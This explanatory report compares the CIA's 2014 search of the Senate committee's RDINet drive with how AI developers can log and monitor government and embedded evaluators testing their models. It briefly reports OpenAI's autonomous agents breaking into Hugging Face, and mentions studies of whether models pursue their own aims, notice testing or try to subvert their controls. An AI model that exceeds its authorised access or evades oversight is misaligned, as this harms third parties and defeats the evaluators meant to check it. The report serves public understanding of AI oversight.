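# Institutions that monitor their overseers: the CIA's 2014 search of Senate computers and the logging of government AI tests

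## Why overseers work on the computers of those they oversee

An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking another institution, such as a legislative committee that supervises an intelligence agency or a public institute that tests the products of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The overseer has to see material that the institution holds, and often can see it only on a computer that the institution runs. Anyone who runs a computer system can record what its users do, including which files they open and what they type. The institution can therefore have a record of the overseer's inquiry, and anyone who reads it may learn what the overseer suspects and how it plans to investigate.

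In the best-known case, which came to light in 2014, the CIA searched a drive that staff of the US Senate Intelligence Committee were using to investigate the agency. AI developers could monitor government testers in a similar way, because public bodies in the United States and Britain examine models that run on the developers' servers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand such access.

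### Why the material stays where it is

An intelligence agency is responsible for protecting its secrets, so it prefers that outsiders, even those with security clearance, read them in its rooms and on its network. The Senate staff read CIA documents about detention and interrogation on RDINet, a network the CIA ran for that purpose. The documents came to millions of pages, so copying them would have been a large project even if they had not been secret.

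AI companies hold similarly large amounts of material. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit then went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much to read that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or hard to follow.

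Developers keep a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it answers, on their own computers more because of their value than their size. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Testers are therefore usually limited to sending the model questions and reading its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, because the tester cannot look inside the model. Deeper access carries risks for the developer. A tester who receives the probabilities behind the model's choice of words can work out facts about its size and design, and one who tests for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

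Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with measures borrowed from other industries: accounts that switch off automatically, access limited to what the task requires, on-site reading rooms with escorts, and audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. The escort and the audit trail protect the developer by letting it watch the tester. A record of the overseer's work may therefore be an ordinary condition of access, and its existence alone is not a sign of bad faith.

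But the Senate staff and government testers expose different parts of their work. The Senate staff read the evidence on CIA equipment and also kept notes and drafts there. A government tester usually works on its own computers and sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get a reply. The tester's notes, scores and draft report stay on its own computers, but it has to send the test questions to the model.

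### A government test from start to finish

Before a test begins, the tester and developer agree on which version of the model the tester will get, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and what the tester may publish. Time is often short. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The tester normally has to explain roughly what it wants to examine, so a first record can exist before anyone has sent a question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled a table of such tests in late 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it lists the US government's testers as covering cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the related safeguards, and the British institute as covering much the same subjects.

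The developer then issues an account. If the account belongs to the tester alone, the developer knows who is behind every request. The account may also carry unusual permissions. A model on public sale refuses many dangerous requests, and its developer may add safety classifiers, programs that flag or block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Refusals and blocks would keep a tester from seeing what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give the US government models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the testers.

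The tester then sends the model its tasks. Some are plain questions and others are scenarios, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, and they may test what the model can do or look for bad behaviour. In a hacking test, the tester might build a mock company network and tell the model to break in. Each command the model proposes and each result the tester's system returns passes through the developer's servers.

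This arrangement can produce the fullest record. A log is a stored record of what a user did on a system, and it may include the content of requests and answers. Metadata are facts about requests other than their content, such as the account, time, size and number of requests. If a safety classifier is running, its flags add to the record, and a flag may lead an employee to read the exchange.

Developers can limit the record through zero data retention, a setting under which they promise not to keep the content of requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic has said that outside evaluations use this setting, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI offered it on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind and xAI answered that they neither log nor retain what evaluators send and receive, though Google DeepMind added that evaluators share prompts and responses when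 both sides agree. These are the companies' own statements, some of them replies to a survey, rather than the results of an outside check.

Zero data retention applies to content, and some metadata is hard to avoid collecting. Google DeepMind gave evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro a larger allowance than its customers get but still capped their rate of requests, and enforcing a cap requires counting the requests.

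The tester collects the answers and scores them on its own machines. A developer with a complete log would then have every question and answer but none of the scores.

Finally, the tester reports its findings to the developer. NIST describes its testers' agreements as a way to share information and prompt voluntary improvements to products, which requires telling the developer what went wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside groups gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that its staff could try to reproduce them. The tester therefore discloses a good deal on purpose, but it chooses what goes into the report, whereas the developer decides what goes into a log unless it has agreed otherwise.

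### Who tests whom at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the Commerce Department, does this work. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, so some tests may run on machines other than the developer's ordinary servers, though NIST does not specify whose.

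All of this is voluntary, as is a White House framework for testing models' hacking ability. The framework grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026, and officials had finished it by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At that point, outsiders could not check whether it restricts what a developer may record.

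By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its agreements predate the change. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A tester with few staff and unsettled leadership is poorly placed to bargain over logging and the other terms on which it uses someone else's computers.

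The UK AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. Besides testing GPT-5, it examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model might pursue aims of its own or notice that it was being tested. Outside testing is uneven among other developers. The Future of Life Institute found that a Chinese state-linked academy was testing models from Z.ai, but it found no mention of outside testing for the models it checked from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

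Of the three Western testers, only the European Commission can compel a provider to give access. From 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information already requested from the provider is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that fails to give access faces fines.

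Two details limit what this power changes. First, it seems to apply mainly after a model's release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, whereas CAISI and the British institute do much of their testing before release. Second, the Commission's request must state its purpose and reasons, so the provider learns something about the inquiry before the first query arrives, regardless of what it then logs. A separate EU code, which developers sign voluntarily, restricts the logging of outside tests.

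### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 two developers promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes their planned access as comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. The Hugging Face break-in was much of the reason for these pledges. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia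 signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Embedded evaluators are private organisations, not government testers, and the developer they examine picks them. They are relevant here because they read internal files on the developer's premises, much as the Senate staff did at the CIA's, and the developer's machines may come to hold their working notes as well as their questions.

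Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its initial embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business. Anthropic pays for the work itself. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that it was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among the protocols. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

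Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has given the clearest account of its terms of access. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, and OpenAI will supply the on-site devices, infrastructure and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may use some of its own tools and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

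Contact with staff is also limited. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can therefore learn who has been talking to its examiners without a log. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

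In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the companies, worried about trade secrets, were also discussing whether their employees should watch embedded teams at work. The article relies on one unnamed source, and the terms Transluce published a month later do not provide for this.

On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones CNA lists cover what companies should monitor in their models, but not what they may record about their auditors.

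## The CIA's search of the Senate committee's drive

The CIA and the Senate Intelligence Committee began sharing a computer network in 2009 without a signed agreement on what the CIA could look at in the committee's part of it. They still disagreed about that when CIA officers searched the committee's drive in January 2014.

Much of the story comes from three accounts by people with a stake in it. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, gave its side in a Senate floor speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014). The CIA's Inspector General, David Buckley, whose office investigates misconduct inside the agency, criticised the search in *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) (SSCI is the committee's abbreviation). A panel that the CIA's director set up to consider discipline then rejected most of Buckley's conclusions in its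 *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015). The CIA blacked out most names and many technical details before it released the two internal reports. Both reports examine only the conduct of CIA officers, not that of the Senate staff.

### The terms of 2009

In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first interrogations under a detention programme that began in 2002. Two committee staff members then spent many months reading cables describing the interrogations. According to Feinstein, they found treatment far harsher than the CIA had admitted to the committee. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to review the whole programme.

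The committee wanted the CIA to deliver the documents to the committee's offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, instead offered access at a secure site in northern Virginia. The committee had told the agency that it would subpoena unredacted documents, including officers' real names and the locations of secret prisons, and the CIA wanted to avoid a long court case. In the resulting compromise, the committee got the unredacted documents, but the CIA kept them on its own computers.

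The two sides set out the terms in several documents over about two weeks. A draft memorandum of 28 May 2009, which nobody signed, required the committee's staff to write and store all their notes and drafts on a system the CIA would supply. It provided for a shared drive open only to the committee and a walled-off group of CIA administrators.

On 2 June, Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Christopher Bond, wrote to ask for a stand-alone computer system with a network drive segregated from the CIA's networks. Within the CIA, only IT staff would have access, and they could not copy or share what they saw without the committee's permission. Panetta replied on 4 June that the CIA staff assigned to the project also needed access, for tasks such as loading documents and reviewing material that the committee wanted to take away. He left any remaining security concerns to the two staffs.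 On 12 June he wrote that they had agreed on operating procedures, but Buckley's investigators could not find a signed agreement, and the Accountability Board could not establish what Panetta was referring to.

Panetta's reply of 4 June extended access to the network from technicians to anyone at the CIA working on the project. Feinstein did not mention this in her speech, where she described the exchange of letters as an agreement on the committee's terms. The CIA Office of Inspector General read the letters much as she did and found a "common understanding" that only IT administrators could enter the committee's drives, and only to run the network. The Board found no clear agreement on the limits of access.

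Ownership of the staff's work product (their notes, drafts, e-mails and other material) was clearer. An undated set of operating procedures made this material the committee's property, under its exclusive control, and described it as stored at the CIA's site for safekeeping and convenience. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014) noted that the CIA had itself called the work product "the property of the Committee" in a court filing.

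### How RDINet worked

The CIA set up RDINet in one of its buildings in June 2009. Staff could log in only from inside that building, and the CIA owned all the equipment. The Democratic majority and the Republican minority on the committee each had a shared drive for their own work.

The committee had asked for a separate network, but the CIA put the documents into a common database and used access permissions to control which ones the Senate staff could open. This made documents easy to release, because nobody had to move them to another system. But the separation depended on the CIA setting every permission correctly, whereas on a separate network the staff could have reached only what someone had put there. The CIA's technicians could see the entire network, including the committee's side.

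Before releasing documents, the CIA had outside contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times. The documents came without an index, according to Feinstein, so the committee's staff asked for a search tool. The CIA installed a Google search appliance, perhaps as early as 2010. When staff found an important document, they often printed it or saved a copy on their own drive.

A fault in the tool could give Senate staff access to documents that the CIA meant to keep on its own side, and the agency did not fix it until April 2013. That month the staff obtained a privileged spreadsheet listing CIA videos and agreed with the agency to destroy it.

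Throughout this time, a unit in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center monitored all of RDINet, as it did the agency's other systems, and its tools recorded nearly all computer events on the committee's side. Each time the staff logged in, they clicked "OK" on a notice that the CIA might monitor their use and that they had no expectation of privacy.

The monitoring flagged one staff member's conduct in December 2009, and that person had to leave the team. The CIA has blacked out what the person did, and the Accountability Board dates some of this conduct to late 2009 in one passage and late 2010 in another. In May 2010 the monitors caught another staff member trying to bypass a block on printing a sensitive document. The staff therefore had good reason to know that the CIA was recording them, but the Board conceded that they may not have known how much. No record shows that the CIA gave them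 the security briefings it had planned.

### The removals of 2010

In May 2010 the committee's staff noticed that they could no longer open some documents the CIA had given them. According to Feinstein, CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed IT contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving such an order.

Feinstein later learned that the CIA had cut off access twice, withdrawing roughly 870 documents, or pages of documents, in February 2010 and about 50 more in mid-May. The Accountability Board describes a single removal of 926 documents in May. The two accounts probably describe the same material, because the totals are so close, but they differ on when the CIA removed it. The Board says the CIA had mixed these documents in with the others by mistake, before anyone had checked them for executive privilege, the president's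 claim to withhold some internal material from Congress.

A staff member objected that a document on the committee's side belonged to the committee even if the CIA had put it there by accident, and that the CIA should not enter that side or take anything from it unilaterally. White House lawyers reviewed the removed documents, and the CIA then restored most of them and withheld those the lawyers considered privileged.

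On 17 May 2010 the CIA's head of congressional affairs apologised to the committee. Feinstein understood the White House and the CIA to have promised no more removals of documents and no more unauthorised access to the committee's network. The Board records only a promise that the CIA would not remove documents again without notice.

The CIA does not seem to have thought it had promised to stop searching. In June 2010 one of its lawyers sought approval to keep checking, at the White House's request, whether particular documents were already in the committee's collection. The next day a CIA lawyer wrote that such checks would only establish whether a document was there. Senate staff sometimes wanted these checks too. In January 2011 one of them asked the CIA to look on the committee's side for documents that seemed to be missing.

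### Why the CIA suspected the staff

While the CIA was releasing documents to the committee, Panetta had his staff summarise them. Their drafts became known as the Panetta Review. The CIA stopped work on them in early 2010, when a federal prosecutor, John Durham, began an inquiry into the same programme. The agency considered the drafts internal and privileged, and it never decided to give them to the committee.

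The committee's staff found them anyway in 2010, according to Feinstein, while using the CIA's search tool on documents the agency had made available. She did not know whether the CIA had released the drafts deliberately or by mistake, or whether a whistleblower had released them. Some carried privilege markings, but so did many other documents the CIA had handed over. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the part of the system that staff could reach, which she believed also happened in 2010. By then the staff had printed the drafts and saved copies on the committee's drive.

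The drafts became more important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed parts of the 6,300-page study of the programme that the committee had approved in December 2012. Feinstein said the agency's own staff had agreed with the committee on some of those points in the Panetta Review. Committee staff took a printed part of the Panetta Review from the CIA's site to a safe in the Hart Senate Office Building. The 2009 letters provided for CIA reviewers to check documents before the committee took them away. This time the staff redacted names and the locations of detention sites themselves, so the CIA did not learn through that check what they had taken.

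The committee then revealed its interest in the Panetta Review by requesting a complete copy on 26 November 2013. Senator Mark Udall repeated the request at an open hearing in December. On 7 January 2014 the White House counsel's office confirmed that the documents were privileged, and the CIA refused the request the next day.

A CIA lawyer suspected that the staff already had the drafts. The Accountability Board gives two reasons for this besides the request itself. Language in a draft committee report closely resembled parts of the Panetta Review, and a staff member had said that they had "seen the real response". Feinstein denied that the staff had relied on the drafts to write the final study. Similar wording would not prove that they had, since both groups had read the same cables. The CIA also knew about the fault in the search tool, and one officer had worried about it since the spreadsheet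 incident.

### The first look

The Board divided the CIA's activity in January 2014 into three "looks". The lawyer who had become suspicious, one of two involved from the CIA's Office of General Counsel, ordered the first on about 9 January to find out whether the Panetta Review was on the committee's side of RDINet.

An IT employee searched for file names containing "WCR" or "SRT", initials from two CIA names for the drafts, Weekly Case Reports and Special Review Team documents. The employee first searched the database of documents the CIA had released to the committee and found no matches. A Google search of the entire network, run with administrator access, found the files on the CIA's side, as expected, but also on a majority staff member's drive. A search from the root of the file system then found them on the majority's shared drive too.

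Around 10 January, the lawyers had IT staff take screenshots of the folder that held the files and demonstrate how a Senate user could have found them. The staff used permissions like a Senate user's to test whether the old fault in the search tool still existed. Officials on both sides described this to PBS as creating a fake Senate account.

The accounts conflict over when this search took place and how far it went. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that three IT employees used their administrator rights to view documents on the majority's drive three times between 9 and 12 January. The Accountability Board dates the searches to 9 and 10 January, while one person involved remembered them happening between 6 and 8 January. Buckley also concluded that someone had opened a few of the files on 9 January. The Board could not find support for this in his interview notes, and it found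 no evidence that anyone had read the committee's e-mails, drafts or other work product at this stage.

In any case the lawyer had an answer. The drafts were on the committee's drive, and the CIA had no record of releasing them.

### The second look

The lawyer now wanted to know whether anyone had opened or printed the drafts. A search of the drive could show where the files were but not who had read them, so the lawyer turned to the monitoring unit in the Counterintelligence Center, which had been collecting data on the network's users for years.

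According to the Accountability Board, on 10 January the lawyer asked the unit who had accessed the documents in the folder between 2009 and the end of 2013. A second request that evening was about whether staff could have taken paper copies to the Senate. Buckley dates the first request to 9 January.

The lawyer told the analysts to report only on that one folder, and not to do the job at all if it meant searching other parts of the committee's drive. In an e-mail on 13 January the lawyer insisted that this was "not a fishing expedition". The Board considered these warnings important evidence of the lawyer's good intentions. The warnings also show how much more the unit could have reported under a broader request, since it held data on everything else the staff had done.

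Who authorised the second look is one of the main disputes. The two lawyers told the monitoring unit that the CIA's director, by then John Brennan, had directed it. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the request or even knew of it when the lawyers made it. The lawyer, however, told the Board that after hearing the results of the first look, Brennan had wanted to be certain what the documents were and whether someone had printed them, and that he repeated this in person or by telephone three times between 10 and 13 January. The Board concluded that Brennan and the lawyer had misunderstood each other. Brennan had not realised that answering his questions required computer forensics, and the lawyer had not realised that Brennan expected nobody to use intrusive methods.

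On the morning of 14 January the CIA's executive director met senior officials, including the acting general counsel. According to the Board, everyone present knew about the first two looks and either approved or did not object.

A contractor was also investigating whether someone inside the CIA had leaked the drafts to the staff. He worked from monitoring data and did not have access to the files. He found no evidence of a leak and suspected the faulty search tool, but he was ordered to stop before he could test that theory.

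### The stand-down order and the third look

When Brennan heard on the evening of 14 January what his officers had done, he ordered them to stop at once. He then proposed that the CIA and the committee investigate together.

The next day Brennan held an emergency meeting with Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss. Feinstein recalled that he described what the CIA had done as a "search". He told them that the staff had copies of the Panetta Review on their shared drive and had opened them many times. In a later letter to Feinstein, he wrote that staff might have improperly obtained or kept sensitive documents, and that he had wanted to discuss a review of the system to find out what had happened.

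Feinstein refused the joint review. On 17 January she wrote to Brennan objecting to any further CIA investigation, and on 23 January she sent him 12 questions about the search.

By then the CIA's Office of Security had resumed the work. Brennan's office had asked it to prepare for the joint review, and on 15 January it took over from the monitoring unit. It gave the job to its Cyber Blue Team, a group of computer analysts. The team initially had orders to carry out a full forensic review of the committee's systems. The Office of Security withdrew those orders before anyone entered the committee's side, and told the team to use only data that the CIA's monitoring had already collected.

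The officer in charge believed that the stand-down order applied to the joint investigation and did not forbid an internal review of existing data. The CIA Office of Inspector General judged this more harshly, because the officer's own office knew that the committee had rejected a joint review, asked Brennan's staff for permission to go ahead alone, and then ordered the review without waiting for a reply. Some of the confusion arose because the stand-down order went out by telephone after working hours and did not reach every contractor promptly. One contractor was still receiving instructions on 15 and 16 January.

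The third look, by the Cyber Blue Team, produced the most detailed results. According to the Accountability Board, the team identified by name the Senate staff member who had first opened the drafts, and found that this person had opened at least 166 files. It also found that the documents had spread to four other staff members, starting on 9 November 2010, and that staff had printed them. The team replaced the names with code identifiers in its final report.

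The team also ran a keyword search across all the majority staff's e-mails on RDINet and read some of the results. Its report included five e-mails from one staff member, which it had reconstructed from monitoring data. The Board acknowledged that this breached the committee's work product, but described the e-mails as inconsequential and without substantive discussion. Buckley's report describes them as messages directing Senate users to particular documents. Both descriptions could be accurate. An e-mail that only points a colleague to a file contains no analysis, but the agency under investigation can learn from it which of its documents the investigators think are important.

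### Two referrals to the Justice Department

Buckley learned of the search within days of the meeting on 15 January and began an investigation at the end of the month. He asked the Justice Department to consider whether CIA officers had violated the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of communications, or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. He dated this referral to 30 January, but the Accountability Board dated it to 3 February.

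On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel sent the Justice Department a criminal referral alleging that the Senate staff might have exploited a software vulnerability on RDINet to obtain the Panetta Review, in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An executive order and a 1995 memorandum require the CIA to report possible crimes to the department. The CIA removed the acting general counsel's name from its reports, but emptywheel (2015), a national security blog, identified him as Robert Eatinger.

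Buckley found no factual basis for the allegation. He concluded that the two lawyers had given the Office of Security inaccurate information, which the acting general counsel then relied on, and that the Cyber Blue Team's results did not support the allegation. The Board disagreed and wrote that the facts had come from the Cyber Blue Team. Interview notes that the Board cites make its account hard to accept in full. An employee who helped the team recalled it concluding that someone had gone directly to the folder containing the drafts and copied them to a place that Senate staff could reach. He did not know how that person had found the folder, and the conclusion he recalled falls short of a finding that staff had exploited a software fault.

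From mid-2004 until the detention programme ended in January 2009, the acting general counsel was the chief lawyer of the unit that ran it. According to Feinstein, the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. Buckley wrote that the acting general counsel had already recused himself from matters concerning the programme when he signed the report, and so knew little of the details. But the acting general counsel told the Board that he had taken an active part throughout January and had recused himself only after Feinstein's speech in March.

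### Feinstein's speech

In early March the press reported the dispute, including claims that the staff had hacked into the CIA's computers. On 11 March Feinstein gave the committee's account on the Senate floor. She denied the hacking, described the 2010 removals and the January 2014 search, and called the crimes report a potential attempt to intimidate her staff. She believed the search might have violated the law and the constitutional separation of powers. She also said she would seek the release of the study's findings, conclusions and executive summary.

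Brennan denied the charge of an improper search, saying, "Nothing could be further from the truth." EPIC, a US privacy group, later collected this and other statements about the case.

The committee still did not know what the CIA had searched. On 13 March it voted to send Brennan its own questions, and Feinstein and Chambliss both signed the letter on 27 March (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2014). Brennan had not answered Feinstein's questions of 23 January. The senators asked who had approved the search, whether the CIA had seen the staff's notes and messages, whether it had tried to limit what it saw, and whether anyone from the CIA had entered the staff's locked offices. The committee had to ask the CIA about nearly every detail because the CIA controlled the network and had the only records of the search.

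### Findings, an apology and no discipline

Buckley completed his classified report on 18 July 2014. The CIA Office of Inspector General's one-page *Summary of Report* (2014) made its main findings public on 31 July. He found that five CIA employees, the two lawyers and three IT staff, had improperly accessed the majority staff's drives or caused others to do so, and that the three IT staff had shown "a lack of candor" when his investigators first interviewed them. He also repeated that the crimes report lacked factual support.

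On one point, the public summary is more favorable to the CIA than the classified report is. It describes the Office of Security as unaware of Brennan's order to stop, but the officer who ran that office's review told investigators that he or she knew of an order and had interpreted it narrowly.

Brennan apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss for the conduct that Buckley had described. He acknowledged that the investigation had "found support" for Feinstein's concern, according to the text quoted in VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*. Feinstein responded that the investigation had confirmed what she told the Senate in March. Wyden took it as proof that Brennan's earlier denials were untrue.

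The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Buckley's public summary and the Board date its decision on the CIA officers to 8 July, but a footnote in his classified report puts the department's answer in April. An anonymous Senate aide told PBS that no one was charged partly because the Senate's computers were on a CIA network, which the agency was entitled to monitor.

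On 6 August Brennan convened the Accountability Board to review the conduct of the five employees. It finished its work in November, and the CIA released the Board's report on 14 January 2015. At about the same time, the CIA published a redacted version of Buckley's report, which EPIC had sued to obtain.

The Board recommended no discipline. It concluded that all five had acted reasonably on a shared system for which the CIA and the committee had no clear agreement, and it rejected the finding that the IT staff had lacked candour. Buckley had concluded that the five acted improperly because, in his view, the 2009 letters did create an understanding. The Board agreed with him that the third look had given the CIA improper access to e-mails, but it blamed poor communication. The officer who ordered that look was not one of the five whose conduct the Board was reviewing.

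### What the CIA gained and what it cost

Within weeks the CIA had confirmed its suspicion and learned which Senate staff had handled the Panetta Review. Its monitoring data went back to 2010, so it could reconstruct what the staff had opened, printed and sent each other more than three years earlier, however careful they were in 2014.

The search did not establish how the staff had been able to access the drafts. A contractor had ruled out a leak as far as he could, nobody had finished testing the theory about the search tool, and the Cyber Blue Team could not explain how the first reader had found the folder. Feinstein complained that the CIA never asked the committee. The search also did not recover the printed copy, which was still in the committee's safe in March.

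The CIA also learned all this too late to influence the investigation. The committee had approved its study 13 months before the CIA first searched the drive in January 2014, and the staff were making final revisions. The case is strong evidence that an institution will use its records of an overseer's work when it suspects wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence that it can use them to obstruct an inquiry, because this one was nearly finished.

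The search gave the CIA names and file counts. It also led to a public quarrel with the senators who oversaw the agency and an internal investigation of five employees, and the director had to apologise for something he had denied. The agency lost the committee's cooperation in a joint review that might have answered the officers' original question. The Senate staff had to make their last revisions while the Justice Department had before it an accusation against them that the CIA's own Inspector General would later call unfounded.

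## The view that whoever runs a system must monitor everyone on it

When the CIA's Accountability Board cleared the five officers involved in the search of the Senate committee's drive, it relied on the principle that whoever runs a computer system is responsible for what happens on it, and so must be able to see what every user does, including users who are there to inspect the system's owner. Most security staff would accept that principle. AI developers can make a similar argument about government testers, and several tests that went wrong in 2026 have strengthened it.

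### The Board's argument

The National Security Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure, and the director passes that duty on to the head of each agency. RDINet held many such secrets unredacted, including informants' names and details of the CIA's dealings with foreign services. The network's security plan followed a 1999 directive that let people open such material only if they had a clearance, formal approval and a need to know. The directive also required the agency to hold individuals accountable for what they did on the system, which is hard without a record of who did what.

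A clearance alone did not entitle someone to see classified material. The directive's examples of a security incident include accidental disclosure and access by someone with no need to know. If the CIA was right that the committee had no claim to the Panetta Review, the review's presence on the committee's drive was an incident even if nobody had done anything wrong.

In the Board's view, the CIA had not set up its monitoring of RDINet specially to watch the Senate staff, and the staff had accepted it. Their acceptance mattered legally because the Wiretap Act does not cover an interception to which one party has consented, and the Board reasoned that the staff consented each time they clicked through the login banner. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who exceed their authorised access, but the Board found no agreed limit that the officers could have exceeded, and it considered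 searches for CIA documents routine.

The Board also cited the two staff members whose conduct the monitoring had flagged in 2009 and 2010 to show that the staff knew, or should have known, that the CIA was watching. In January 2010, one of them told a gate guard about having a camera in the secure building but did not hand it over for inspection. The two cases also suggest that the monitoring was useful, since the CIA might otherwise have missed them.

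Nothing the two sides wrote in 2009 covered what the CIA could do once it suspected a breach. The Board concluded that the agency could therefore follow its standard security practices, as long as it protected the committee's work product.

Finally, the Board asked whether a reasonable person could have acted as the officers did, not what the best course would have been. It conceded that reasonable people could judge the same facts differently. The lawyer who ordered the first two looks had wanted to confirm a breach before telling superiors. The Board thought this sensible, because a false accusation would have embarrassed the agency and damaged its relations with the committee. The Inspector General's office thought the lawyer should have taken the suspicion to the Office of Security instead. The Board answered that this could have led to the same controversy or a worse one. It had some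 evidence for this, because the Office of Security ran the third look, in which CIA staff read the committee's e-mails.

This standard excuses the officers better than it defends the search, because five people can act reasonably under unclear rules even when the rules are bad.

### What a developer has to protect

Developers worry most about theft of a model's weights. In early April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and expanded its monitoring so that it can see unexpected behaviour on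 its machines as it happens.

Government testers' accounts carry a particular risk because they often give access to models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Anyone who steals a tester's login gets the same model, and if the developer has promised not to watch that account, the thief can use the model unobserved. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to monitor these accounts, even though they are the ones testers would most like to keep private.

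Appendix 4 of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists security measures that developers who sign the code agree to take. Some are ordinary precautions against phishing and shared accounts. Others protect unreleased models. Signatories limit how fast a model can produce output, which makes it harder to extract the weights through an interface. They also limit how many people have less protected access, in case one of them is disloyal or loses control of an account. Employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights undergo background checks.

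Signatories also install detection tools on "all networks and devices" and keep a security team to respond to the alerts. These tools look for signs of an attack in network traffic or in what programs do on a computer. Appendix 4 has no exception for equipment that outside evaluators use, although signatories may replace a listed measure if they explain how the replacement achieves the same objective. A developer that followed the list would probably have such software on any laptop it lent to embedded evaluators, and could have a record of much of what they did.

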